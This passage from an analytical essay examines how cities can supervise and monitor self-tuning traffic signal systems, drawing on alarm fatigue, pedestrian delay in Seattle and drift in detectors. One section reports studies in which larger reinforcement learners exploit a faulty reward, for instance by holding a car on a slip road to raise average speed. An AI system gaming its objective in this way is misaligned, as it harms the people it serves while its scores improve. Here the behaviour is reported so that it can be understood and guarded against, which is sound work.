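These failures would have set off alarms in the control room. But the metro already produced about 5,000 alarms a week for blocks that seemed to contain a train when they were empty, and about 3,000 for blocks that seemed empty when the computer expected a train. Together, they averaged one every 76 seconds. About 100 of the metro's 3,000 blocks caused most of these alarms. Because there were so many alarms, the metro classed them as minor, and the computer deleted any that nobody had acknowledged within 60 seconds.

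The NTSB concluded that the flood of alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, who could not have been expected to know that a collision was coming. Their displays weren't designed to warn of one. The driver of the moving train had probably come to trust the automatic control. She applied the emergency brake, but by the time the stationary train was fully in view it was too late to stop.

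Drivers and managers might also have caught the fault, but they had got used to similar ones. According to IEEE Spectrum, drivers didn't report the block because brief losses of speed commands were common, and managers gave low priority to faults in the train control system. So the controllers' inattention was partly a result of other people's decisions. Somebody could have repaired the 100 worst blocks, which would have made an alarm for a missing train stand out much more.

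The effect of false alarms on the people who received them at Fort Totten also applies to self-tuning systems. The NTSB supported new software that would detect a train's disappearance as it happened and produce fewer false alarms. But the metro's software followed fixed rules, so Fort Totten doesn't show how a self-tuning system fails, and a traffic detector that misses a car is far less dangerous than a track circuit that misses a train.

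### When every car asks for help at once

Even attentive staff with good alarms can respond to only a limited number of them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, driverless cars' requests for help from remote staff reportedly piled up.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every ten hours on a normal day, and each request takes one minute to answer. Two people could handle the resulting 80 requests an hour, but a cautious company employs five, who can answer 300 an hour. Then the traffic lights fail across the city, and each car asks for help every half hour. The staff now receive 1,600 requests an hour, so the queue grows by 1,300 an hour. After 15 minutes, 325 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait over an hour, probably stopped in the road.

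The company had more than twice the staff it needed on an average day, but it was still badly short because the cars all met the same problem at once. A storm, a network fault or a bad software update may likewise affect traffic signals at hundreds of junctions within a few minutes. All 67 controllers on Interstate 24 share one policy, so a flaw in it could appear at many signs at the same time. Automation also tends to give each operator more junctions to cover.

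Answering every request in the example promptly would take 27 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on other days. It would be much cheaper to give each car or junction a safe fallback that works without anyone's permission. Staff could then deal first with the places where the fallback was causing trouble.

### A policy that has moved on

SCATS in Dublin and the Washington metro both followed rules that stayed broadly the same. If a control policy changes itself, the operator also has to keep up with what the software now does. Bainbridge argued that people build up useful knowledge of a process by using it and seeing the results. When the system learns while in service, some of that knowledge becomes out of date.

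How much of an operator's knowledge goes out of date depends on how often the policy changes and how often the operator sees a given kind of event. If the policy changes once a week, an operator who watches it handle a football crowd every fortnight is two versions behind at each match. If heavy snow comes once a year, the operator is 52 versions behind, and last winter's experience may be misleading. The operator's knowledge is therefore likely to be oldest for rare events, which are the main reason for having an operator.

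Faults also become harder to recognise when the system learns. If a side street's green suddenly falls from 25 seconds to 12 under a fixed rule, and the traffic looks normal, the operator has good reason to suspect a broken detector. Under a learning policy, the software may have shortened the green because 12 seconds is enough. Suppose a fixed system surprises its operator once a week and half the surprises are faults, which makes them worth checking. If learning adds nine harmless surprises a week, only one in 20 is a fault, and the operator will probably start to ignore them, as the controllers in Washington did with their alarms.

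A system that adapts can hide a fault by compensating for it. Bainbridge noticed that ordinary automatic controls can "camouflage" a failure until it is too large for them to correct. For example, if a detector gradually starts to miss cars, a learning policy might give that approach more green time for each car it counts. Traffic would keep moving until the detector failed altogether, and the operator would then suddenly face a problem that had been developing for months.

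This argument doesn't apply to watching for bad results, since an operator in Dublin can see a blocked lane on camera whichever version of a policy is running. It applies to predicting the system's next move and finding the cause of a problem, which require an up-to-date picture of the software. The 18 experiments don't measure how much worse people become at these two tasks when a system keeps changing, because they varied the amount of automation, not whether its behaviour changed. The claim is plausible, but it is an inference from how people learn.

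### Oversight as a formality

Ben Green, a specialist in algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that a rule requiring human oversight can do harm if the people involved can't really provide it. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, an assumption nobody had properly examined. The research he reviews suggests that people can't do so reliably.

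Green also argues that such policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. A city with doubts about an unreliable signal optimiser might buy it anyway because an operator can always override it. But an operator watching 500 junctions has no realistic chance of knowing when to step in, and the city can still blame them when something goes wrong. The EU AI Act's duty of human oversight could be abused in the same way.

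Green has since pointed out that overseers often have many cases to review and little time, according to Hindi (2025) in *Green*, a University of Michigan news item. Employers can change time pressure, so this complaint is partly about how organisations use people. But Green doesn't think a city should assume that better conditions will work. He wants evidence that people can do the job before a government adopts the system.

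### Time, clear signals and practice

Supporters of supervision reply that most of these failures come from badly designed jobs. They think people can supervise well if they have enough time, alarms that signal real problems and regular practice.

People have more time to take over traffic signals than trains. Bainbridge accepted that people can take over a process by hand if it can safely be left for several minutes while they diagnose the problem, but thought that failures lasting only seconds need an automatic response. A poor split of green time usually causes a growing queue, and the roadside controller still prevents conflicting greens, so an operator who takes five minutes to understand the problem can often still help. In Champaign, police who took over a junction before a concert kept traffic moving towards it better than the adaptive system did after they left, although the police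 knew about the concert in advance.

Clear signals help people to use that time. On Interstate 24, some staff now check the cameras when the speed-limit signs change unexpectedly. The sign changes show them where to look, and they work out the cause themselves. Bainbridge also recommended that software make decisions at a speed and by methods that the operator can follow, even if another method would be more efficient. For a learning system, this might mean releasing a new version once a month, with a short note on what has changed, instead of altering the policy after every cycle.

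Bainbridge suggested that operators practise by running the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by using a simulator if that isn't possible. Manual practice at a junction needn't delay traffic much. If 1,000 cars an hour pass through and each waits five seconds longer than usual, half an hour of practice adds about 42 minutes to drivers' combined waiting time. Practice on a simulator doesn't delay drivers, and staff can use it to rehearse the annual snowstorm with the current version of the policy. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

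After the Fort Totten crash, the Washington metro had drivers control acceleration and braking on every train, while the automatic system continued to enforce the speed limit. This gave drivers constant practice but lost the benefits of automatic driving, so cities are unlikely to put thousands of signals under manual control.

The evidence for the reply is encouraging but thin. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* includes a case where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so people don't always defer. In four of the nine experiments that switched the automation off, more automation didn't make people worse at coping. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) cites some studies that found an unsuitable level of mental workload in drivers of partly automated cars, and others that found about the same level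 as in manual driving. These results show that supervision can work in some conditions, but not that half an hour of practice per shift is enough to create those conditions in a traffic control room.

The reply also means that a city automating its signals to save staff time would have to spend some of that time on practice for emergencies that may not happen. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

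### A test with hidden faults

A trial could measure whether operators supervise a system less well when it keeps changing itself. Working control-room operators would supervise a realistic simulation of their own city for several months. One group would watch a fixed policy, and a second would watch a policy that changed every week. A third would watch the same changing policy, but with notes on each new version and regular practice in manual control.

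The researchers would then introduce faults without warning, such as a detector that sticks or a policy that gives one street too little green time. They would record how many faults each operator noticed, how long it took, how much traffic delay built up, and how often the operator intervened when the system was working properly. The last measure matters because an operator who overrode everything would catch every fault.

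The formula for the size of the approval trial in Tees Valley also gives the number of faults that each group needs here. For shares of faults noticed, it becomes

16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the average share of faults that operators notice and d is the difference between the groups. If operators notice 80 per cent of faults with the frozen policy and 60 per cent with the changing one, each group needs about 84 faults. At one fault a month for six months, that means 14 operators in each group. A difference of 10 percentage points around the same average would take 336 faults and 56 operators. Results from the same operator tend to be alike, so the true numbers would be somewhat higher.

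One fault a month is probably far more than operators would face in practice, and it would keep them unusually alert. Some operators should therefore go the whole six months with a single fault near the end. Each would provide only one result, so this part of the trial would need many more people, but it would most closely match the job cities are asking operators to do.

The trial should also include a group of simulations with no operator, in which an automatic monitor switches to fixed timings when queues grow too long. If the monitor limited delay as well as trained people did, a city would have little reason to rely on human supervision for those faults. If people caught faults that the monitor missed, the city would know which faults its operators should watch for.

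## How a self-tuning system can do harm while its own measures improve

An automatic monitor that checks for long queues will miss any harm the sensors don't record as a queue. Suppose a controller lengthens the cycle at a junction from 90 to 142 seconds, and pedestrians still get 20 seconds of crossing time in each cycle. The lights change less often, which wastes less time, so 900 drivers save 2 seconds each. The 80 pedestrians who cross in the same period each wait about 25 seconds longer. The controller records the 1,800 seconds that drivers save but not the roughly 2,000 seconds that pedestrians lose.

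The harm here arises because the objective leaves out pedestrians, not because anything has broken. A controller can also do harm while appearing successful when drivers respond to its timings, its sensors no longer measure the street accurately, or a neighbouring controller has to handle the traffic it releases.

### An objective that leaves people out

Detectors in the road count every car, but a push button shows only that somebody wants to cross, not how many people are waiting. The controller compares cycle lengths by vehicle delay and picks the longer one, and recorded delay falls. A learning policy would then rate long cycles more highly and choose them more often.

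SCATS can miss pedestrians because it logs the time of the first button press, and people who arrive later normally add nothing to the record (Levinson, 2026, *Testing Pedestrian Flow and Delay Estimation from First-Actuation Latency*). At 11 junctions in Sydney, an observer counted 1,744 pedestrians but only 513 presses.

Measuring how long people actually wait can mislead too. In a separate set of videos from three Sydney junctions, 666 of 2,003 pedestrians crossed before they got a walk signal. The total waiting time would have been 12.9 hours if everyone had obeyed the lights, but the recorded total was 8.5 hours. If longer waits lead more people to cross on red, the recorded waiting time leaves out part of the harm.

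Counting people instead of vehicles wouldn't necessarily reverse the decision in the example. With 1.2 people in each car, the people in cars would save 2,160 seconds in total, more than the pedestrians would lose. But each pedestrian would still lose 25 seconds so that each person in a car could save 2, and comparing the totals doesn't show whether that is fair.

In 2017, the Seattle Department of Transportation (SDOT) switched on SCOOT along the Mercer Street corridor. The system covered 32 junctions, according to ITS International's *City of Seattle implements SCOOT adaptive traffic management* (2017). Ostrow's critical local account, *Adaptive Signal System Kicks Pedestrians To The Curb* (2017), includes the department's own figures. Eastbound drivers saved 18 seconds in the morning and 2.7 minutes in the evening, while westbound journeys got slower. Some pedestrians waited more than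 three minutes to cross.

Part of the reason was that the signals could skip the walk phase for two or more cycles. SDOT's *Pedestrian Signal Timing Policy* (2021) treats the cycle time as the longest a pedestrian has to wait, but that holds only if every cycle includes a walk phase. With a 90-second cycle, a pedestrian who just misses one walk phase waits four and a half minutes if the next two are skipped. As Ostrow points out, the department's before-and-after evaluation didn't measure the effect on pedestrians.

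In *Adapting to Mercer Street* (2017), SDOT explained that it chose this design because showing a walk signal in every cycle, even when nobody was there, would be inefficient. After complaints, its engineers lengthened the walk time at six junctions and shortened the cycle across the Uptown area by 12 seconds. SDOT (2017) reported that the extra walk time had not slowed traffic along Mercer Street in the first two weeks. Two weeks is a short test, and the department was assessing its own changes, but the result suggests that some of the pedestrians' lost time had not benefited drivers.

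SCOOT follows a fixed rule, so this kind of harm can occur without learning. Learning widens the search, which may turn up ways to raise the score that no engineer would have considered.

### Learners that exploit a faulty reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether a more capable learner does more damage when its reward is faulty. This early work used a simulation in which the learner drove some of the cars but did not control traffic signals. The learner received the position and speed of each car it drove and of that car's immediate neighbours, then chose how hard the car should accelerate or brake. The other cars followed a standard model of human driving.

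The true objective was short journeys with little acceleration. Pan and colleagues trained the learner on four faulty versions of it and varied the size of the neural network:

| Fault in the reward | Did larger networks do worse on the true objective? |
|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes |
| Average speed instead of journey time | Yes |
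| Speed measured only near a merge | Yes |

In the third fault, cars were joining a motorway from a slip road, and the learner was rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. With a small neural network, it let the cars it controlled merge, which slowed the others slightly. When the network was larger, it kept its cars stopped on the slip road.

Some invented numbers show how stopping one car can raise a score based on average speed. Suppose ten cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, and letting an eleventh join slows all eleven to 17. If the eleventh car stops instead, its driver never gets home, but the average is (10 × 20 + 0) / 11, or about 18.2 metres a second.

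In all three harmful cases, the true result fell sharply once the network passed a certain size. In the traffic simulation, the true result also got worse when the learner could choose its acceleration more precisely, while the faulty score stayed about the same. A city that tested a modest version of a policy and then bought a more powerful one might therefore get no warning from the earlier test.

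Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, returned to this kind of traffic task and offered an explanation. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so somebody might sensibly choose it as a reward. The link breaks when the learner does something people rarely do, such as parking on a slip road. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalised the learner for entering situations that are rare in ordinary driving.

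The scores below are based on total journey time, so they are negative, and closer to zero is better. Each trained result is the median of five training runs.

| Policy | True score, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Ordinary simulated driving | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed, with no safeguard | −57.38 |
| Trained on average speed, with the most effective penalty | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true objective | −0.93 |

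Without the safeguard, the result was about 25 times as bad as ordinary driving. With it, the learner did better than ordinary driving even though its reward was still wrong. This is encouraging, but the table gives the result for the penalty strength that worked best, and choosing that strength required the true score, which a city that had forgotten about pedestrians wouldn't have. The method would also help less with signals if the ordinary timings already neglected pedestrians, because it keeps the policy close to those timings.

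### Signals designed to be fair

Researchers can change the reward to count the people it leaves out, but few have. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 recent papers on using machine learning to control several junctions and found two that included pedestrians in the reward.

Their own controller, for a simulated corridor in Melbourne, loses one point per second for every person held up, whether on foot, in a car or on a bus. In the rush-hour simulation, the average vehicle delay fell from 311 seconds under fixed timings to 134, and the average pedestrian wait fell from 304 seconds to 72. Fixed timings that keep pedestrians waiting for five minutes are a very weak baseline, so another learned controller is a more useful comparison. The other controller cut the pedestrian wait to 57 seconds but left the vehicle delay at 238.

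Neither result is clearly the fairer one. A reward that counts everyone equally still favours the larger group. More people travel along the corridor in vehicles than on foot, and Zhang and colleagues think this is why their controller favours vehicle flow in the quieter periods.

Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy to run eight signals for both pedestrians and vehicles. Compared with fixed timings, the policy cut average waits by up to 67 per cent for pedestrians and up to 52 per cent for vehicles. The two groups' interests don't always conflict, at least where the old timings served both badly.

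Fairness between drivers is a separate problem, which Riehl, Weiss and colleagues (2026) addressed in *FairSCOSCA* with a system that does not learn. They built an imitation of SCOOT and SCATS, whose exact workings are commercial secrets, and added a penalty that rises exponentially with the time drivers have already waited at a red light, so long waits count far more than short ones. In a simulation of five junctions in Esslingen, Germany, the longest delay averaged 852 seconds over 20 runs, compared with 878 for the ordinary version and 1,247 for max-pressure control, which neglected the side roads.

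The improvement over the ordinary version is small, and the paper's tables conflict on how the change affects delay. One shows average delay falling from 127 to 114 seconds, while another shows it rising for drivers from both the main road and the side roads. Neither table includes pedestrians.

Supporters of self-tuning can fairly reply that a city can correct the system's objective, and that the correction can be simple. By January 2021 nearly 480 junctions in Seattle showed a walk signal automatically, according to SDOT (2021). Queensland Transport and Main Roads' *Reducing pedestrian delays* (2020) advises engineers to consider pedestrians' waiting time when setting the maximum cycle at busy crossings. *Pedestrian signal timing can be improved through control strategies at intersections*, from NITC, a transport research centre in Portland, describes an algorithm that gives pedestrians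 priority, which researchers tried on real streets in Portland, Mesa and Flagstaff.

Cities can also estimate pedestrian numbers from the push-button logs they already have. Levinson's method uses the time until the first press, which tends to be shorter when more people are arriving. Suppose the first press comes 20 seconds into the red on average in eight cycles, and nobody presses in two other cycles with 60 seconds of red each. That makes eight arrivals in 280 seconds, or one every 35 seconds. Many people come in groups or don't press, so Levinson multiplies this rate by about 2.2, which gives one person every 16 seconds. For a single crossing, the estimate is typically out by 22 to 24 per cent, which is accurate enough to show whether 80 people are waiting or 800.

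These corrections all depend on somebody noticing who the measures leave out. In Seattle, campaigners also asked the city to measure cyclists' delay, but the city did not clearly promise to.

### When drivers respond to the lights

Navigation apps connect the lights to drivers' choice of route. Suppose a residential side street carries 200 cars an hour and has 20 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle. If 0.5 cars a second can leave on green, the street has room for 400 an hour, so it is running at half its capacity. Then:

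1. An app calculates that the side street is a minute quicker than the main road and sends 100 more cars an hour along it.
2. The detectors count 300 cars an hour, which is 75 per cent of capacity.
3. The controller gives the side street 30 seconds of green, taking the extra ten from the main road. The side street can now handle 600 cars an hour and is back at half its capacity.
4. The main road has become slower, so the app has more reason to recommend the side street.

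The side street is as comfortable as before by the controller's measure, but its residents have 50 per cent more traffic outside.

Live learning adds a slower feedback loop, because the policy trains on traffic that its own timings helped to create. For example, a long green might draw many drivers to a side street. After a month, the street would seem busy enough to need the long green, and the data would not show that many of the cars came because of it.

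The evidence for the drivers' part in this loop comes mostly from simulation. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) combined GPS records of travel demand in three cities with routes recommended by Google Maps, TomTom, Bing Maps and Mapbox. In light traffic, following the apps reduced carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, it reduced emissions only while few drivers used the apps. As more did, the reduction shrank, disappeared or became an increase. The study also cites research that found traffic moving from motorways to local streets and parks. The study covers only navigation, so it doesn't show what happens when traffic lights adjust to the diverted cars.

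There are hints of this problem on real roads, such as the unstable diversion advice on the Long Island Expressway. Extra traffic can also cancel out an improvement. After Seattle finished rebuilding Mercer Street as a two-way street in 2014, journeys took about as long as before because many more cars were using it, according to The Urbanist, a local news site.

Drivers may also stop using a road when it becomes less convenient. Better Streets' *Green Lights More Often*, from an Australian campaign group, quotes official notes that the network had "worked well" by the eighth week of a Sydney trial of shorter signal cycles. The group takes this as a sign that some traffic had gone away. It could equally mean that staff had adjusted the signals or that drivers had got used to them.

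An engineer can break the loop by capping the side street's green at 20 seconds. The extra 100 cars would then slow the street down, the app would register the delay, and some drivers would return to the main road. Until they did, residents would have a queue outside their homes. If the other route is a wide road with few homes on it, though, diverting traffic there may be the best use of the app and the lights.

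### Sensors that stop matching the street

A failed detector can give the same reading as an empty road. Suppose 300 cars an hour use a side street, or 7.5 in each 90-second signal cycle, and the detector there fails and registers none of them. The controller cuts the green light to its minimum of 7 seconds, which lets through three or four cars. The real queue then grows by about four cars a cycle, or 160 an hour.

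Because of the broken wire, the controller's model counts that queue as zero, which lowers the sum of the predicted queues. The controller then gives the spare green time to the main road, which lowers the sum further, so the performance score improves.

With a frozen policy, the trouble should start to clear once somebody repairs the detector, but if the policy is still learning, the effects of the fault can outlast the repair. If each cycle produces one result, and each result moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards a new value, the estimate moves 88 per cent of the way in 20 cycles. Half an hour of false readings is therefore enough for the policy to learn that this street hardly needs a green light, and it then needs data from real traffic to correct the error.

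Pedestrian push buttons are sensors too. Residents' complaints about Mercer Street included a missing button at Roy Street and 3rd Avenue North. Where the walk signal depends on a press, the controller never registers anyone waiting at a crossing without a button. Miscounted traffic also contributed to the poor results in Champaign.

Roadworks cause a subtler error, because the detectors can work perfectly while the controller's assumptions are wrong. Suppose cones narrow an approach, cutting the rate at which cars can leave on green from 0.5 a second to 0.3. The controller calculates that 30 seconds of green can clear 15 cars, but only nine get through. If 12 arrive every cycle, the model shows the queue clearing each time, but it actually grows by three cars. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting. SCOOT's cross-checks should detect the error once stationary cars reach the upstream detector,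 but by then the queue may be blocking the junction behind.

New travel patterns do the same thing more slowly. If a supermarket opens and the share of drivers turning right rises from 10 to 30 per cent, a controller that still uses the old share will underestimate the queue for that turn.

The system's policy can change over time, just as traffic can. The International Transport Forum's 2019 report *Governing Transport in the Algorithmic Age* warns about software that rewrites itself, and gives the example of a driverless car whose code no longer resembles the version a regulator licensed. Similarly, if an engineer tests a traffic signal in spring, both its policy and the traffic on the street could be different by autumn, so the test may no longer apply. Someone could also deliberately feed a system false data, with much the same effect as a fault.

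The simplest protection is to treat a long period without detections as missing data. When a detector registers no traffic for an unusually long time, the controller can give every movement a reasonable green. Seattle's automatic walk signals work on the same principle, so pedestrians still get their turn when a button is broken. This approach wastes some green time on streets that really are empty.

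Learned policies may also cope with change better than this account suggests. Poudel and colleagues trained a policy that still worked in simulation at traffic volumes that weren't in its training. But more ordinary traffic is an easier test than false sensor readings. Riehl and colleagues left sensor failures and incidents for later research.

### Controllers that push delay onto each other

Two controllers can each act to reduce delay in their own area and together increase it in both. Suppose two neighbouring towns each have 1,000 hours of delay a day. Either town can hold traffic back at its boundary, which saves 100 hours in that town and adds 130 in the other. If both do this, each town has 1,030 hours of delay a day.

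| | Delay in town A | Delay in town B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither holds traffic back | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Only A does | 900 | 1,130 |
| Only B does | 1,130 | 900 |
| Both do | 1,030 | 1,030 |

If both towns are holding traffic back and town A switches its system off for a week as a test, its delay rises from 1,030 to 1,130 hours. The test shows that the system saves town A 100 hours, and town B would get the same result. Both tests are accurate, but each town would have 30 fewer hours of delay if neither had the system. Learning wouldn't help, because each policy would receive a higher reward for continuing to hold traffic back.

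The same conflict can arise at a motorway junction. SCOOT was moving cars along Mercer Street towards Interstate 5. About a year after it started, the state transport agency installed ramp meters on the five lanes that lead from the street onto the motorway. If the street signals send 20 cars a minute and the meters admit 15, the queue between them grows by five cars a minute, and a ramp with room for 60 cars would be full in 12 minutes. Until then, traffic would flow freely on the motorway and clear well at the junctions upstream. The Urbanist described this arrangement just before the meters came on, so its article doesn't establish whether a conflict occurred.

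Simulations support the general point. In the Melbourne corridor, the average rush-hour delay per vehicle was 311 seconds with fixed timings calculated separately for each junction, compared with 258 seconds with a coordinated green wave. In the 33-junction simulation of max-pressure control, using the rule at eight well-chosen junctions saved more travel time than using it at all 33.

The best-documented clash on a real street occurred in Seattle's University District, where engineers installed cameras that could detect a surge of pedestrians. According to SDOT's *University District Transportation Technology & Safety Improvements*, the signal controller couldn't process several systems at once, so the city couldn't fully evaluate the cameras. Nobody reported harm, but the case shows that two improvements can interfere with each other when they share a signal controller.

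Giving both areas a single objective would remove the incentive to shift delay from one to the other. For the two towns, a controller that minimised total delay would never hold traffic back, because doing so adds 130 hours of delay to save 100. SCOOT does something like this on a small scale when it includes the adjoining streets in each offset decision. But the state runs the motorway and the city runs the street, so they would have to agree on how much a minute on each is worth. A fault in a joint system would also affect a larger area. Sharing data on the ramp queue is a smaller step that would at least stop the street signals from sending cars to a full ramp.

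### Finding out how common these harms are

The evidence is uneven. Real roads have shown that each ingredient exists, but the more dramatic results come from simulators.

| Source of harm | Seen on real roads | Shown only in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete objective | Waits of over three minutes for pedestrians in Seattle | Learners that exploit a faulty reward |
| Drivers' response | Unstable diversion advice on Long Island, and extra traffic after the Mercer Street rebuild | Navigation apps that raise emissions when many drivers use them |
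| Faulty sensing and drift | Miscounted traffic in Champaign and a missing button in Seattle | A learned policy that copes with unfamiliar traffic volumes |
| Conflict between controllers | Systems that one signal controller in Seattle couldn't run together | Local control that does worse at every junction than at a chosen few |

Nobody can estimate from these cases how often such harm occurs. The trouble on Mercer Street became known because people in a busy district complained, filmed the crossings and invited officials on a walk. Newspapers might never report a similar fault on a quiet suburban road. Mushkani's simulated override doesn't provide an estimate either, because the long waits were built into the simulation.

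A random sample of junctions would give a fair estimate of the share with serious uncounted delay. If researchers checked 100 junctions and found such delay at ten, the true share would probably lie between about 6 and 17 per cent. If they found none, it would probably be below 3 per cent. At each junction they would need to measure everybody's waiting time, including that of cyclists and bus passengers, and separately count the people who crossed on red.

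Measuring the other harms would require different records. To measure diversion, a city would have to switch the self-tuning on and off in alternate weeks, count cars on the parallel streets, and compare the counts with the routes that apps recommended at the time. For sensor faults, it would have to record when each fault began and when somebody reported it, and measure the queue independently in between. To detect conflicts between two controllers, it would need logs from both, timed by the same clock, and would also have to measure traffic on the road between them.

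Much of this information exists but is hard to get. The campaign group WalkSydney complains in *Why won’t Transport for NSW share SCATS Traffic Signal Phasing Data?* (2025) that Sydney's records of when each signal phase runs are not public. With those records, outsiders could calculate the longest possible wait at every crossing in the city and, using Levinson's method, roughly estimate how many people were waiting.

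## How to monitor a system that changes itself

Sydney's phase records could show who waited too long last month. Monitoring means collecting such figures while a system runs, early enough for somebody to act on them. People who want to stop requiring approval for changes rely heavily on monitoring, arguing that a city needn't check a change beforehand if it can find a bad one quickly and undo it.

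Boston's experience partly supports them, because its engineers discovered many bad timing changes only by measuring traffic after they had approved them.

### The price of finding out late

Requiring approval delays good changes, while relying on monitoring leaves bad ones running until somebody finds them. To compare these harms with invented figures, suppose a city makes 100 timing changes, 33 of them bad. Each good change saves people a total of 2 hours a day, and each bad one wastes the same amount. Monitoring finds and reverses a bad change after five days. If engineers review the changes first, they reject half of the bad ones and none of the good ones.

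| Arrangement | Hours lost while good changes wait | Hours lost to bad changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring alone | 0 | 330 | 330 |
| Approval after 14 days, then monitoring | 1,876 | 165 | 2,041 |
| Approval after 1 day, then monitoring | 134 | 165 | 299 |

Slow approval does badly here, and quick approval is slightly better than none. If each bad change loses 20 hours a day instead of 2, the total loss is 3,300 hours with monitoring alone and 1,784 with one-day approval. Approval is therefore most useful when it is quick, or when the harm from a bad change is much greater than the benefit of a good one.

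The five days that monitoring takes matter just as much. If it took 50 days, the first row would also come to 3,300 hours. A harm that no monitor measures could continue for years.

### What to watch

The monitor should check the detectors first, because most of the other figures depend on them. It has to distinguish a broken detector from an empty street. If cars arrive independently and a detector normally counts n of them per cycle, the chance that it counts none is e⁻ⁿ. With 7.5 cars a cycle, that chance is about one in 1,800 for one cycle and one in 3 million for two in a row, so the monitor can report a fault after two empty cycles, or three minutes. At night, with one car every two cycles, it would need 45 minutes to reach the same confidence. Real cars travel in groups, so the waits should be somewhat longer.

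A detector that misses only some cars is harder to find. Operators can check for this by comparing its counts with those of neighbouring detectors. If 400 cars an hour leave one junction and the detector at the next junction usually records 380 of them, a fall to 290 means that either the detector is missing cars or drivers have changed their route.

*Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports simulations in which performance depended much more on the share of cars that faulty detectors missed than on the share of lanes with faults. It may therefore be better to repair one detector that misses most of its cars before several that miss a few. The paper's controller combines data from detectors and connected vehicles, and uses one source alone if the other is unavailable.

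Other software reconstructs the missing readings. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, tested such a program on seven simulated networks derived from real cities and reported a 12.75 per cent reduction in average travel time when sensors failed. They also ran it for about nine hours with physical roadside sensors and a commercial signal controller. It produced a decision in 99.79 per cent of 32,389 cycles, missing about 68. But the program starts only after something else has flagged the readings as suspect, which Li and colleagues assumed had already happened. A city would still need a way to detect the fault.

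Changes to the policy need a different test. Engineers can keep a file of 10,000 recorded traffic situations, including rush hours, concerts and snow, and run every new version on it. If the new version's decisions differ from the previous version's in 150 situations, that may be ordinary learning. If they differ in 1,200, and 900 of those decisions shorten the green light on the same street, an engineer should look at that street before the new version controls traffic. The test works even when nobody can interpret the neural network. Engineers should also compare each version with the last one that people approved, because differences of 1.5 per cent a week could add up to 78 per cent in a year.

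How often guards step in is another useful signal. On Interstate 24, they replaced about one in seven of the policy's decisions in the eastbound rush hour. A rise to one in three would suggest that the policy no longer suited the road. A fall to zero could mean that the policy no longer needed correcting or that the guard had stopped working. Engineers can check whether the guard still works by sending a forbidden action, such as a three-second green light, to a test copy of the controller.

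A city also has to measure outcomes separately for pedestrians, cyclists, bus passengers, and drivers on main and side roads. It should record the longest waits as well as the averages, and count traffic on parallel streets.

Finally, someone has to check the monitor, since a broken one sends no alerts, just like a working one with nothing to report. Once a week, an engineer could add a false fault to the monitor's data, without affecting the lights, and time how long the staff take to respond.

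### Separate sensors and separate measures

The speed-limit policy on Interstate 24 looked much more accurate when measured by its own radar than by separate cameras. A monitor that relies on the same sensors as the policy would also overstate the policy's accuracy.

An optimiser's own scores can be too favourable even if its sensors work perfectly. Haidian's software can generate about 200 sets of timings. If all 200 were equally good, but each estimate of delay had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, the best-looking set would seem about 8 seconds better than average. A fresh measurement would probably show no gain. The false gain grows with the number of sets compared, and with only ten it would be less than 5 seconds.

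New sensors need to measure something the existing ones don't, because a second set of cameras that records only vehicle delay would provide no data on pedestrians. The city could use bus location data, push-button logs, hand counts and portable cameras that film the crossings. Ten sets of portable cameras, each moved once a week, would take almost two years to cover 1,000 junctions. A sensible compromise is to make rough estimates at every junction and accurate measurements at a random sample.

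Once a city has a good measure of pedestrians' waiting time, it will probably want to add that measure to the reward. This may well improve the policy, but the measure will no longer be an independent check, so the city would need another, such as the share of people who cross on red.

### Adding up small rises

An alarm that sounds only above a fixed limit can miss a steady deterioration. Factories have long used a method called the cumulative sum, which adds up small deviations until they become hard to dismiss:

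S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

Here S_t is the running total, x_t is the latest reading, m is the normal value and k is how far a reading can exceed normal without adding to the total. The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a threshold, h. The total can't fall below zero, so a good month can't build up a negative total that would hide a later bad one.

Take a crossing where pedestrians normally wait 45 seconds, with k at 5 and h at 20.

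| Reading | Average wait | Change to the total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 seconds | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 53 seconds | +3 | 3 |
| 3 | 58 seconds | +8 | 11 |
| 4 | 60 seconds | +10 | 21, alarm |

A fixed limit of 65 seconds would not have triggered an alarm on any of the four readings. If the wait instead rose to 55 seconds and stayed there, the total would grow by 5 with each reading and trigger the alarm on the fifth.

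If the wait settled at 49 seconds, though, the alarm would probably never sound. With 400 pedestrians an hour for 12 hours a day, the extra four seconds each would add up to more than five hours of waiting a day. Whoever chooses k is deciding how much extra waiting the city will ignore, which is partly a political decision.

A smaller k would catch more of this but would also react to random variation in the readings. If that variation has a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the settings in the table give a false alarm less than once in 10,000 readings. At 10 seconds, they give one about every 40 readings. Averaging over four times as many pedestrians halves the standard deviation, but at a quiet crossing each reading may then take a day instead of an hour.

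If the software recalculates the normal value, m, every month from recent data, a wait that grows by 2 seconds a month will always look almost normal, even after it has risen from 45 to 69 seconds over a year. Engineers should therefore set m using data from before the system started running, with separate values for different times of day and seasons, and change it only with someone's approval.

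### Two faults among 1,680 alarms

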